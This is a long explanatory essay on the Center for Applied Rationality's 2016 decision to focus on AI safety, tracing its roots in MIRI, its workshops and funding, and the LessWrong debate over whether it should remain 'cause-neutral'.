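# CFAR's 2016 refocus on AI safety and the dispute over cause neutrality

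## CFAR before December 2016 and the meanings of "cause-neutral"

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches thinking skills to adults in short residential workshops. It grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that tries to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and took its present name in 2012. On 3 December 2016, co-founder Anna Salamon announced on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of CFAR's students and donors met, that CFAR would now aim explicitly at AI safety. Some of these students and donors objected because they had thought of CFAR as "cause-neutral", meaning that it would teach anyone to reason better, whatever that person meant to do with the skill. Salamon answered them in a second post nine days later.

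How much CFAR gave up in December 2016 depends on what it had been until then and on what "cause-neutral" means, because people were using the term in more than one way.

### The workshops

*What's going on at CFAR?* (Salamon, 2025) describes a workshop as a four-and-a-half-day retreat with about 25 guests, about a dozen staff and volunteers, and classes small enough for work in pairs. Some workshops were larger. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, which Issa Rice and Vipul Naik compiled from public records, reports that CFAR gave 32 participants as typical and 60 as the upper end. In the early years, the full price was $3,900, including food and lodging on site. Julia Galef, a CFAR co-founder, offered scholarships in an early announcement, *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*.

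Sam Frank attended a CFAR workshop in Berkeley in the summer of 2013 and described it in his 2015 Harper's article, *Come With Us If You Want to Live*. Classes took up about six hours a day, and conversation continued well into the night. The classes drew heavily on the work of Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who catalogued errors in human judgment, and included sessions on building habits and "delegating to future selves".

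The techniques are fairly ordinary. On the first evening of CFAR's *Sample schedule*, participants write a "bugs list" of things in their lives they want to fix or start doing, which gives them real problems to work on in later classes. The next morning they learn to use their "inner simulator", CFAR's name for the intuitive sense of how a scene will play out. They imagine that their plan has failed, notice which explanation comes to mind first, and change the plan to address it. A "trigger-action plan" ties a small action to a definite cue, such as opening a draft after putting down a coffee cup. In goal factoring, which Frank saw a guest teacher present, participants identify the motives behind something they do and ask whether something else would serve those motives better.

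Vice's *The 'Rationality' Workshop That Teaches People to Think More Like Computers* (2016) describes a friend of the reporter who had tried for years to swim regularly and, after a workshop, was swimming two or three times a week. When CFAR asked participants to rate how glad they were that they had come, the average was 9.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. A LessWrong reader pointed out that people who have just spent $3,900 have a reason to believe the money was well spent, and proposed a control workshop that would teach useless techniques at the same price. The objection is fair, because a satisfaction score collected a few days after a workshop can't show whether participants were thinking better or had just enjoyed the long weekend.

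CFAR puts the median age of its participants at 25, with half between 22 and 30 and a tenth over 40. At the workshop, Frank met mathematicians, software engineers, financial analysts, employees of Google and Facebook, and a scientist who studied soot. There were about three men for every woman. Participants came for different reasons. One man, whom Frank had seen at MIRI's offices the day before, gave humanity about a 30 percent chance of getting through another century without an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement by AI. But he had come to the workshop to stop procrastinating. Frank's roommate, who worked on neural networks at Google, had come on a whim.

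### Out of the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, a name it kept until 2013. Starting in 2006, he wrote a long series of blog posts on cognitive bias, probability and other topics, which in Frank's account drew lay readers towards his theory of how to build a "friendly" AI. LessWrong opened in 2009 to host those posts. Teaching rationality therefore already served a purpose connected with AI before CFAR existed.

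In a January 2016 New York Times passage quoted by Rice and Naik, Jennifer Kahn wrote that Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about the risk from AI and often dismissed it. By her account, Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to find a way around that problem.

Salamon started with a week-long camp, beginning on 28 May 2011, which she advertised as a "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A longer "Rationality Boot Camp" ran through that summer. In 2012 she announced three more camps, called "Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness". Existential risk had dropped out of the advertising, or at least out of the title, just as the camps were becoming a separate organisation.

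CFAR's founders drew up its articles of incorporation in July 2011 under the name Feynman Foundation and changed the name to Center for Applied Rationality a year later. Galef became president and Salamon executive director. Andrew Critch, a mathematician, and Michael "Valentine" Smith were also founders.

Some of the arguments for a separate organisation concerned donors. One commenter on the *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* argued that people who gave to the institute expected their money to go to AI research, and that most people whose reasoning might improve would never do anything connected with AI. Others on LessWrong added that there must be donors who cared about rationality but had no interest in AI, and that a separate organisation could accept their donations. This second argument gave such donors grounds to expect that their money would not go to AI.

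The separation between CFAR and MIRI was never very deep. While MIRI still had its old name, Yudkowsky told LessWrong readers that it would not be viable in the long run unless CFAR succeeded. When asked if he had another plan, he replied that his backup plans looked a lot like founding CFAR again, because he knew of no other good way to find money and researchers on the scale he needed. Critch was both a founder of CFAR and a research fellow at MIRI. A former workshop participant, commenting in 2016 on Salamon's announcement, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, mentioned as common knowledge that the two organisations shared staff and office space.

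### What the founders wanted

LessWrong readers first heard of the project through a call from Yudkowsky. The Singularity Institute wanted to spin off an organisation that would write exercises for local clubs, high schools and colleges, run boot camps and seminars, and hold a yearly conference. The job description did not mention AI. The aim was to make large numbers of people somewhat more rational, which the community called "raising the sanity waterline".

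Salamon's statement of founding principles described a community that she wanted to have three properties. Competence was the ability to get things done by working hard, following through on plans, organising people and starting businesses. Epistemic rationality was the ability to form accurate beliefs, especially where data are scarce and wishful thinking is tempting. Do-gooding was a desire to make the world better for everyone in it, together with an eye for projects that might help a lot. None of these properties specifies a cause either. But do-gooding requires more than clear thinking, and its preference for projects that help a lot is close to the reasoning that first led Salamon to AI risk.

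Looking back in 2022, she said that the large vision had been real. The founders had imagined reaching hundreds of thousands or even millions of people through clubs and schools, and Yudkowsky had spent time on a lesson about sunk costs that someone with little training could read aloud to a group. But by the 2012 minicamps, the plan had mostly shrunk to teaching people who were unusually easy to teach, meaning those who would pay, practise and care. One reason she gave was that charging students would make CFAR answerable to them rather than to a third party who wanted other people to think differently. She also thought CFAR knew how to run a good camp, while she had few good ideas for reaching the general public. CFAR still made some wider efforts, including helping with a rationality class at the University of California, Berkeley, and offering extra financial aid to applicants who seemed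 likely to teach others.

CFAR's decision to give up on mass education is easy to confuse with its 2016 refocus on AI safety. It had made that decision by 2012, more than four years before it announced the refocus, and Salamon's stated reasons for it had nothing to do with AI. In 2016 CFAR was a small school for selected adults, and the dispute was about whom it should select and why.

CFAR's founders had different aims for it. Salamon has said that she worked on CFAR, at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less isolated. Galef and Smith joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral rationality organisation. Salamon acknowledged this in a footnote to *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016) and took the blame for the mismatch.

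### AI programmes and the 2016 grants

CFAR ran programmes for AI safety well before it announced a focus on the subject. In July 2015 it held the three-week MIRI Summer Fellows program, which helped MIRI recruit researchers. That same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, recommended $111,757 for CFAR to hold a workshop for 45 promising AI students. A week-long workshop for AI researchers followed in late August 2016, and one participant described it warmly in *Bay Area II*. Meanwhile, the number of main workshops rose from seven in 2013 to nine in 2014, then fell to four in 2015.

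CFAR had also spoken fairly openly about wanting a particular kind of student. One listener later recalled CFAR staff explaining why at a 2014 conference of the effective altruism movement (EA), whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In this account, the staff said that the world has big problems, that CFAR can teach only a few people, and that people pick up qualities from one another. CFAR would therefore look for people with some mixture of rationality, altruism and competence, put them in a house together and hope that each quality spread.

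Most of CFAR's donations in these years came from people worried about AI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder with close ties to effective altruism, began supporting CFAR with two grants, each over two years. In May it gave $304,000 for the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a free two-week camp for high-school students exceptionally talented in mathematics. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*, says the funder was especially interested in the chance that students would become more aware of effective altruism and its concerns, including risks from advanced AI.

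The second grant was for $1,035,000, and Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* dates it to July 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* explains the reasoning. Open Philanthropy was interested in the workshops mainly because they brought people into effective altruism or tied them more closely to it. It noted that CFAR was "particularly interested in growing the talent pipeline" for work on AI risk, and it thought CFAR had already had some success there. Its examples were the MIRI Summer Fellows and the founding of the Future of Life Institute, in which it believed CFAR's workshops had played a significant part. It also cited an example unrelated to AI, the startup Wave, which makes it cheaper to send money abroad and whose founder credited CFAR with influencing its success.

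Open Philanthropy also wrote that CFAR's management and operations fell below the standard it normally expected of grantees. CFAR budgeted $720,000, about 70 percent of the total, for organisational improvements such as better salaries, an operations hire and outside accountants. Another $120,000 was for a European version of SPARC, and $100,000 for workshop scholarships.

Open Philanthropy awarded the grant five months before Salamon's announcement, partly because CFAR had already succeeded in drawing people into work on AI risk. Someone who knew CFAR only through an open workshop could easily have missed its connection to AI risk. The classes Frank described were about habits, goals and bias, and he did not mention one on AI.

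### Two meanings of "cause-neutral"

Within effective altruism, "cause-neutral" usually describes how someone picks a cause. In *Giving What We Can is Cause Neutral*, Hutchinson (2016) applies the term to people who choose whom to help by how much they can help them rather than by personal connection. Her example of the opposite is a donor who gives to a campaign for gay marriage in Church of England churches because her own family all married in the same parish church, even though she knows other charities would do more good with the money.

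A reader was puzzled that, under that definition, an organisation could work only on global health, take no interest in any other cause, and still be cause-neutral. Hutchinson accepted this, replying that if current focus counted against neutrality, only people whose job is to compare causes would be neutral.

The reader meant something different by the term, and that meaning is the one at issue with CFAR. In this sense, an organisation is cause-neutral if it serves all causes alike. A cause-neutral school favours no cause in whom it teaches, what it teaches, or what it hopes its students will go on to do.

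MIRI illustrates how much the two meanings differ. Suppose its founders had compared malaria, factory farming, nuclear war and AI with no prior attachment to any of them, and had concluded that work on AI would do the most good. They would have been neutral in Hutchinson's sense, even though the institute they built would do nothing for malaria.

Stefan Schubert's *Understanding cause-neutrality*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism published in March 2017 partly in response to the CFAR argument, distinguishes four meanings of the term. Cause-impartiality, which is Hutchinson's meaning, is choosing causes by impartial estimates of their impact. Cause-generality is building something that any cause can use, such as money or good habits of reasoning. Cause-agnosticism is being unsure which cause is best, and cause-divergence is investing in several causes at once. Schubert noted that cause-impartiality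 does not commit anyone to the other three. When Salamon wrote that CFAR could not be "cause-neutral", he took her to be rejecting cause-agnosticism and cause-generality, meaning that CFAR would not pretend to have no view about which cause mattered most and would not give every use of rationality equal weight.

That doesn't affect impartiality, which Salamon could claim both before and after December 2016. Her critics were mostly asking for generality, and CFAR's earlier record on that is mixed. The open workshops taught general enough material, but the student body was already shifting towards AI by 2015, and the founders gave different accounts of what the staff hoped students would go on to do.

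Even at the time, people disagreed about how to describe CFAR's mission. Four days after Salamon's second post, Zolayvar (2016) posted the claim *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* for discussion, adding that CFAR had now revised the mission to focus partly on AI safety. Salamon replied that she wanted a "wrong question button". Her own phrase for the mission was "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She called this a totally different thing, and admitted that she had not yet worked out how to say it clearly.

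## What Salamon's two posts argued and promised

Salamon presented her announcement of 3 December 2016, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, as the first of several posts that would show outsiders what CFAR was becoming. She wrote that the staff had spent recent months looking for a simple, clear mission. She hoped for something like the overhaul of the old Singularity Institute under Luke Muehlhauser, which she said had replaced chaos with a structure people could understand. She set out the new mission in three bullet points, which covered why AI matters, what AI safety work lacks, and whom CFAR should therefore teach.

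### Why CFAR should teach a few people

Salamon claimed fairly little about AI itself. CFAR wanted what she called an "existential win", meaning a stable, positive future for humanity, and its view of the danger roughly matched that of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Her argument used the book's claim that general AI will be an enormously big deal if anyone ever invents it, but she did not say when that might happen or how likely it was. When a reader asked why CFAR had picked AI over other threats, such as nuclear war or totalitarian governments, she said she was working on a post about it and would probably have it up in about four days.

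Most of Salamon's argument rests on her claim that AI safety was held back less by a lack of supporters than by weak "collective epistemology", or how well people form beliefs together. She was wary of any "spreadable viewpoint" that people pass on without the reasoning behind it. Missing the reasoning hardly matters in a vaccination campaign, because doctors already know what they want everyone to do, and a parent can rightly get a child vaccinated without understanding immunology. She argued that AI safety was different because building a safe AI is a research problem, and nobody yet held opinions that would solve it if everyone else copied them.

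That is a good reason to want researchers to think better, but to justify sending them to CFAR, CFAR would also have to show that its training improves the kind of thinking that research needs. Salamon offered no figures on this in the announcement, although CFAR had already run workshops for AI researchers. A reader of CFAR's new mission statement asked how two earlier programmes had turned out, one for machine-learning researchers and one on AI safety strategy. Those results would have been the obvious evidence to give. A commenter on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* who planned to donate to MIRI asked whether to give to CFAR instead. Salamon called both very good buys but expected the case for MIRI to be somewhat more straightforward. This seems right, since MIRI employed people to work on AI safety, while CFAR hoped to improve the thinking of people who might work on it.

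She named three groups of students, and said CFAR had already been focusing on them:

- graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning who cared, could think, and wanted to think better;
- students and others in effective altruism who wanted careers that would do the most good;
- "rationality geeks", who wanted to work out how thinking succeeds when it does, and how to make it succeed on a subject as confusing as AI safety.

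Salamon suspected that these people would raise humanity's chances of survival the most for each dollar of CFAR's present efforts. She admitted that this was partly about CFAR, presumably because it depended on whom CFAR was good at teaching. She also jokingly asked readers whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker who had them. Her point was that a school for a few people can benefit everyone else if it picks people whose mistakes would be unusually harmful.

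The list also included people who wouldn't do technical research. A reader of *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* asked whether to send people they knew in policy, management and networking to CFAR. These people would work on important parts of the problem but never do technical research. The reply was that CFAR would love to help train them. The rationality geeks on the list didn't have to work on AI at all.

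In a footnote to the announcement, Salamon explained that "we believe" meant CFAR as an organisation would plan and act as though these views were true, not that every member of staff held them. She compared it to a promise from CFAR to send someone a T-shirt, which would bind the organisation and not each employee. She wanted staff to be free to follow the evidence, while outsiders could still predict what CFAR would do. An instructor could therefore doubt that AI was the most important problem and still work there, but CFAR would choose which programmes that instructor taught, and who attended them, on the assumption that it was.

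### Brier-boosting

If AI safety is shorter of good thinking than of supporters, CFAR shouldn't spend its time recruiting supporters. Salamon admitted that everyone, including CFAR, thinks they're right, and that it would be natural to try to get everyone else to adopt the staff's favourite models of AI strategy. People call this "signal-boosting", "raising awareness" or "outreach". CFAR would instead spread general thinking skills rather than its current opinions, an approach she called "Brier-boosting".

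The name comes from the Brier score, which measures the error of probability forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many events. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

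Jonah Sinick pointed out in a comment on the announcement that a lower Brier score is better, so boosting someone's score would mean making their forecasts worse. He also had a more substantial complaint, about small probabilities. Suppose four people give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.000001, and the event occurs. The table gives their Brier scores and their scores under the logarithmic rule Sinick preferred, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better in both columns.

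| Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 4.61 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 13.82 |

When an event happens, having lowered its probability from 0.5 to 0.4 is a small mistake that adds 0.11 to the Brier score. Lowering it from one in a hundred to one in a million is a huge mistake, but it adds only about 0.02, because the score for a single event can't exceed 1 and a forecast of 0.01 already scores about 0.98. Under the logarithmic rule, the same two changes add about 0.22 and 9.21, because the increase depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.25 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

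Sinick gave a second example, from basketball. If a player has a 90 percent chance of making each of three free throws, and the throws are independent, the chance of making all three is 72.9 percent. Three separate forecasts of 90 percent and one combined forecast of 72.9 percent therefore make the same prediction. Yet if all three throws go in, the separate forecasts add a total of 0.03 to a running sum of Brier scores, while the combined forecast adds about 0.073. The logarithmic rule gives about 0.316 either way.

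The designer of the Credence Game, which trains players to attach probabilities to their answers, agreed that logarithmic scoring was better and thought the name made CFAR sound as if it had too few mathematician friends. Another commenter, Sarah Constantin, thought helping people find the truth for themselves was already called the Socratic method. When a third reader asked whether Salamon really considered the Brier score the best measure of accuracy, she replied on 4 December that the name was "just a pun". She had wanted a phrase to contrast with "signal-boosting", and she believed that improving people's accuracy is better than promoting almost any particular view.

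So Sinick's mathematical objection applies only to the name. The pun does raise a measurement problem, though. A forecast can be scored only if someone is alive to check the outcome, so a correct forecast of human extinction could never be scored. CFAR could have tested its students on nearer questions and hoped that the skill carried over to AI. Salamon didn't explain in the announcement how CFAR would know whether it had improved anything.

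### The deleted note and the mission statement

After talking to visitors at CFAR's open house, Salamon added a note to the announcement about what would continue. She granted that CFAR's aim was "explicitly AI Safety", but wrote that it still needed an art of rationality and a community who supported it, and would invest at least something in both. CFAR would also run some "explore" workshops to fill gaps in the art, if it had the money. Staff would plan some of these by backchaining from AI safety, which means working backwards from that goal to the steps needed to achieve it. They would run others more freely, because Salamon thought play helps to produce a full art of rationality.

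A reader commenting on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* pointed out that the post had been more careful than the note. In the original text, Salamon had written that CFAR cared a lot about AI safety, but she had not called it a new focus. The reader would have been much happier with a CFAR that aimed at rationality in general and had one project on AI safety, even if its short-term activities were nearly the same. Salamon agreed that framing mattered and deleted the note, though she copied its text into her reply. The note had contained her plainest statement that AI safety was the aim and her plainest promise of work that didn't start from AI, so anyone who later read only the post missed both.

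Another commenter had misread the title as "CFAR's new focus: AI safety" and noticed the actual wording only during this exchange.

In the same thread, Salamon promised that CFAR would continue the open workshops, "at least for now", with less direct attention but probably about the same total development time. The reasons were that people doing varied things add to the art of rationality and keep it honest, and that CFAR still depended on workshop fees for part of its budget. She also said that CFAR was trying to set up instructor training and would be glad to help other people run their own workshops. None of this committed CFAR to keeping the open workshops if it found another source of money.

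By 10 December, CFAR had also put a longer mission statement on its website, which readers discussed on LessWrong under the title *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)*. CFAR said it would give high-quality training to a small number of people "in an unusually good position to help the world". One reader asked whether there was any evidence that its students were better placed to help than people of the same IQ elsewhere in rich countries.

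Most of the complaints were about the writing. One reader listed nine phrases from the first few paragraphs that would put newcomers off, including "original seeing", "thinker/doer" and "double crux", CFAR's name for a way of finding the belief on which a disagreement turns. The statement linked to explanations of some of them, but the reader thought newcomers would still have a lot of work to do. Another noticed that "existential risk" and "AI safety" appeared undefined in the second bullet point. A third thought the document was closer to "Anna's thoughts on CFAR's identity" than to a mission statement, and wanted a short version. These complaints matter more than style complaints usually do, because Salamon had said the posts were supposed to make CFAR intelligible. CFAR now describes its aim more simply, as an "arena where rationality geeks can come trade notes" about how minds work.

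The statement had compared CFAR to a driver who isn't sure of the direction but shouldn't slow down because of it. One commenter accepted this reasoning for a car, which can go only one way at a time, but argued that an organisation can try several directions at once. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it applies to CFAR only if a dozen or so people can try several directions without doing them all badly.

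Salamon's shortest version of the mission was "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", which she wrote in reply to Zolayvar on Arbital, a website for debating claims. She had wanted a "wrong question button" there because the format pushed people to argue over whether a claim was true or false, when she wanted them to ask what it meant and whether there was a third possibility. Arbital's heading for the discussion, *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety*, was itself a claim to accept or reject.

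The phrase can be understood sensibly, though it sounds like a contradiction. A government might pay for pure mathematics because it wants better engineering, and still get more out of its mathematicians by letting them work on what interests them. Salamon had made much the same point about play in the note she deleted. But if existential risk is the reason for the whole enterprise, it will probably also determine what CFAR cuts when money runs short, and her note had made the "explore" workshops conditional on funding.

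### What CFAR would keep and what it refused

LessWrong dates Salamon's second post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, to 12 December, although comments from two days earlier already link to it. Between the two posts, several people had told her they wanted CFAR to stay cause-neutral because they, too, thought AI safety was incredibly important. They expected an explicit focus on AI to put off some of the people CFAR needed. Salamon answered by separating the different things people might want from cause neutrality and discussing which of them CFAR could still provide.

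Salamon promised that CFAR would give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even where the staff thought some of it was misleading or might lead to the wrong conclusion. One reader couldn't follow this, and another offered an example. Bob, a libertarian, asks Alice, a social democrat, what she knows about a government policy question. Alice will be tempted to give him only the evidence for her own side. She could instead tell him everything relevant that she knows, or pick out the information that someone with Bob's preconceptions would find credible. The reader understood Salamon to mean that CFAR would resist Alice's temptation, and the reply was that it would, or would at least seriously try.

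CFAR would also try to introduce students to skilled thinkers they would want to meet, whatever those thinkers' views. It would let students develop their own values and arguments, even if they ended up disagreeing with the staff.

Her broadest promise was to cooperate with each student's "extrapolated volition", which roughly means what a person would want after knowing more and thinking it through. She turned this into a fairly practical test: CFAR shouldn't do anything that would work less well if people knew the reasoning behind it. A hypothetical workshop on habits and goals whose real purpose was to get talented programmers interested in AI risk would pass only if the programmers would still be glad to come after hearing the whole plan. The test also required CFAR to be open about caring more about AI than about other causes, which it did in the announcement.

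A commenter who liked these promises called them unusual and wanted CFAR to include them in even its shortest descriptions of its mission, partly so that its staff would take them more seriously. This was good advice because the promises depended mostly on how seriously the staff took them. An outsider would find it very hard to check whether an instructor had left out an inconvenient argument.

Salamon then listed what CFAR couldn't or wouldn't do. Replying to the first item, the same commenter agreed that it would be a bad idea for staff to pretend they had no views, or for an organisation to hide its views, but suggested that CFAR avoid taking positions it didn't need. Another item, which a reader quoted under *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, was to emphasise all uses of rationality equally and aim the workshops equally at everyone. Salamon refused because CFAR was "too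 small to pursue all opportunities without horrible dilution", and would miss the most useful ones if it tried. The reader was surprised, having thought of rationality as the general principles of finding truth, and asked how far CFAR had found that teaching needed to vary with the intended use.

Salamon's refusal would stand even if the same class suited an AI researcher and a malaria researcher equally well. CFAR had limited places and instructors, so it had to choose whom to teach. She proposed choosing by backchaining, which meant asking who would do more for AI safety with better rationality skills and could also train those skills with CFAR.

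CFAR's critics wanted neutrality. Salamon gave it up in choosing whom to teach but kept much of it in the teaching, where students would hear all sides and reach their own conclusions. She also promised to be open about what CFAR hoped they would do. Someone who cared mainly about honest teaching could accept those terms, but someone who wanted CFAR to look equally hard for students working on poverty or animal welfare could not.

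### Galef, Smith and the earlier mission

Part of Salamon's second post covered CFAR's history and how its mission had come to change. In a later comment, she said that concern about AI had motivated her throughout. The first minicamps of 2012, when CFAR was still legally part of MIRI, included a class or two on AI safety, but the organisers then dropped the subject from the official programme. After that, her concern showed mostly in her efforts to keep control of the organisation, her choice of whom to admit, and her wish to teach Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities as evidence comes in), which she thought people needed to follow the argument about AI risk. CFAR kept explicit AI content out of the main workshops even when it was running separate AI safety programmes.

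That history makes her admission about Galef and Smith more serious than it sounded in 2016. In a footnote to *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, she wrote that she had "goofed this up historically in several instances", most notably with these two, and blamed poor planning. She argued that most lapses of integrity involve no plan to deceive, as when a friend promises to finish a project by Tuesday and then doesn't. She expected to do better now that CFAR had a simpler and clearer mission.

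The comparison is probably fair about her intentions, but it understates the problem. In the comparison, everyone knows by Wednesday that the project is late, whereas two of CFAR's founders could work for years on what they took to be a cause-neutral school while a third chose students partly with AI in mind. Running workshops would not have forced them to discuss the difference. A clearer mission would help prevent such misunderstandings among staff as well as donors.

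Meanwhile, Galef was preparing a small spin-off called Convergence, which would host double-crux conversations between effective altruists and people in fields such as technology and academia. Salamon said it would start under CFAR's auspices and have no opinions on AI.

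## The objections and the replies to them

The most detailed case against the refocus came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness, in a comment on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. The lawyer had attended one of the 2011 minicamps and expected to stop making modest annual donations to CFAR. The lawyer called AI risk a very important cause and was happy for CFAR to run seminars for people working on it, but thought making it the purpose of the whole organisation would damage the methods CFAR taught.

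### Distortion

If CFAR's official position were that AI risk matters most, its staff would teach people who agreed and spend their evenings with friends who mostly agreed too. The lawyer expected "an enormous temptation" to favour methods of reasoning that support the official position, so that students would get the best tools for making people work on AI risk instead of the best tools for thinking. Even if its staff stayed perfectly honest, CFAR could learn less by meeting only people who prioritise AI, if those people tend to think alike.

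A commenter on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* described a possible example of this. A friend in the investor Peter Thiel's circle had proposed starting a new country by hauling nuclear power plants to Antarctica and melting the ice. The commenter thought the plan was stupid, but the same friend came up with a profitable business about six months later. The commenter thought most people around CFAR would never have had the Antarctica idea, because they hadn't practised having ideas. This is only an anecdote, but a group of similar people would find it hard to notice that they lacked this kind of practice.

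The blogger Ozy made the distortion argument using a different cause: deworming, the treatment of intestinal worms with cheap tablets. One commenter on *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement* summarised the scenario roughly like this: GiveWell, which evaluates charities, spins off a rationality group that decides to devote itself to deworming. Ozy thought that if knowing how to read a study were an important rationality skill, the group might still shy away from teaching it. Or the group might run a pilot class, notice that the students had become less enthusiastic about deworming, and conclude that reading studies makes people more irrational. The example fits because researchers disagree about how much deworming helps, and a careful reader could easily become less enthusiastic about it.

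Several people answered that deworming was the wrong comparison. The tablets already exist and cost very little, whereas nobody has a solution to AI risk, so people working on it need to think better than they do now. That is a reason for AI safety to have a rationality school, but the school would be no less likely to want a particular answer, and higher stakes could easily strengthen that preference.

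Another commenter said Ozy had confused acting as if something were true with believing it. A person can devote a career to AI safety while thinking there is only a 10 percent chance that it will matter. Salamon's footnote about what "we believe" meant made much the same distinction. A careful person can probably maintain that distinction, but an organisation will find it harder because most of the people who apply to work there, fund it and attend its classes will believe the claim it acts on.

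A third answer was that CFAR specifically meant to teach the skills needed to evaluate AI risk, and that mistaking a student's well-founded doubts for bad reasoning would be so basic a failure that CFAR would have failed even without a conflict of interest. But competence doesn't remove the need to guard against bias. Doctors who run drug trials are mostly competent and honest, and they still arrange not to know which patients got the drug.

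The best reply to the distortion objection was that a school determined to look neutral may also distort its methods, by playing down what good reasoning implies about AI. The commenter who raised this thought it might already have happened at CFAR. The reply is fair, because Salamon and most of the donors already cared about AI in 2016, so CFAR had no disinterested position to return to. Its realistic choice was whether to state its preference openly. The distortion objection is right about the danger, but the refocus created only part of it.

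Salamon's promise to give students all the information they would want deals with instructors who leave out inconvenient evidence, but not with the distortion Ozy described, in which a class that would have changed people's minds never gets into the curriculum.

One reader of the announcement proposed a thought experiment that makes this worry more precise. Two CFARs start with the same team, one focused on general rationality and the other on AI safety, and they can't share work. After two years, each writes a curriculum for the other's focus. The AI group has lost little by specializing if its general curriculum is as good as the general group's own. But if the general group writes the better curriculum for AI researchers, the refocus has failed even on its own terms. Nobody could run this experiment, but people could predict its result, and most of the argument on both sides included no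 such prediction.

### Measuring progress

The lawyer pointed out that AI risk has no clear measure of progress, which makes it hard to tell whether a new thinking technique is any use. With global warming, experts and laypeople can both look up the average temperature. Someone who spends ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing or preventing a single warhead knows they are doing a bad job. But outsiders couldn't judge work on AI risk without technical expertise, and if CFAR trained all the best experts and they came to regard it as a source of wisdom, few of them might still be able to accuse it of failure.

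A defender in the thread granted that there were "no obvious feedback loops" but said CFAR's staff wanted to work on such risks anyway because the risks were important enough. That is a good reason to work on AI risk, but it isn't evidence about whether a class for AI researchers works.

The objection confuses measuring whether humanity has become safer with measuring whether a class improved someone's forecasts. CFAR can do the second without the first. Its general workshops weren't giving it clear results either. A commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* remembered Salamon describing follow-up conversations in which one participant after another listed things they had done, but said they didn't know if the workshop had anything to do with it. The connection had seemed obvious across many conversations, but the commenter wondered how well CFAR could communicate that to anyone who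 hadn't been doing the follow-ups.

The lawyer also said that seminars for AI researchers would let CFAR test its theories on a real-world example. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint that AI risk gives no results to test anything against. A commenter on Ozy's critique, partly guessing at Salamon's reasons, better explained why AI might be attractive as teaching material. The commenter suggested that most people have little use for probability theory or for sifting through mediocre evidence, so CFAR had struggled to build lessons on forming accurate beliefs and needed a project that required that skill.

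A confusing problem plausibly shows people which skills they lack, but it can't show that a lesson has taught them those skills until somebody finds the right answer. The lawyer's objection about feedback therefore holds, but more narrowly than he or she stated it. CFAR could use AI as teaching material, but it would have to test the teaching on something else.

### Four AI seminars or two

When someone complained that the lawyer had listed costs without weighing them against benefits, the lawyer replied by comparing what CFAR would gain and lose by specialising further. By the lawyer's rough description, half of CFAR's effort already went to AI researchers. Full specialisation might mean four seminars a quarter for them, instead of two for them and two for the general public. CFAR would gain two AI seminars a quarter but lose every technique it would have learned from people interested in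 other things. The lawyer expected the loss to be so much bigger that moving from 50 to 100 percent would increase AI risk.

The numbers were only illustrative. Using them, two AI seminars would reduce risk as much as four only if techniques from the public workshops doubled the value of each seminar, which is a lot to expect.

The required improvement is smaller if the extra seminars are worth less than the first two, which seems likely, since CFAR would presumably invite the most promising researchers first. If the first two are worth one unit each and the third and fourth half a unit each, all four are worth three units, and the public workshops have to improve the AI seminars by only 50 percent. In general, the improvement needed equals the value of an extra seminar as a fraction of the value of one of the first two. A good technique found this year would also improve seminars for years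 afterwards. The lawyer could therefore be right, but gave no reason to think the improvement would be that large.

The argument holds up against an appeal to the size of the stakes. Another of Ozy's critics said that if CFAR was right about AI, the difference in value was so great that CFAR could defensibly make AI safety its primary goal even if it expected that AI would probably not turn out to be the biggest problem. But the lawyer claimed that full specialisation would make AI risk worse, in which case higher stakes are a stronger reason not to specialise.

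In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, a defender of the focus replied that counting seminars overlooked how the focus could help people plan together. People can make plans that depend on each other's plans if they have common knowledge that everyone in the group is dedicated to AI safety, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The defender argued that nobody could count on that dedication if CFAR kept presenting itself as more or less neutral. The defender thought the benefit would be hard to quantify, and distrusted anyone who was confident that it was small.

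Coordination of this sort is valuable, but the refocus probably didn't provide much of it. The new mission didn't bind individual staff, and the rationality geeks among the students didn't have to work on AI. The announcement made CFAR's plans common knowledge, which would help a donor or a partner organisation, but two people at a workshop couldn't infer from it that they were both dedicated to AI safety.

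The same defender thought that CFAR's decision to give up neutrality could lead others to take AI safety more seriously. This fits badly with Salamon's plan not to recruit supporters.

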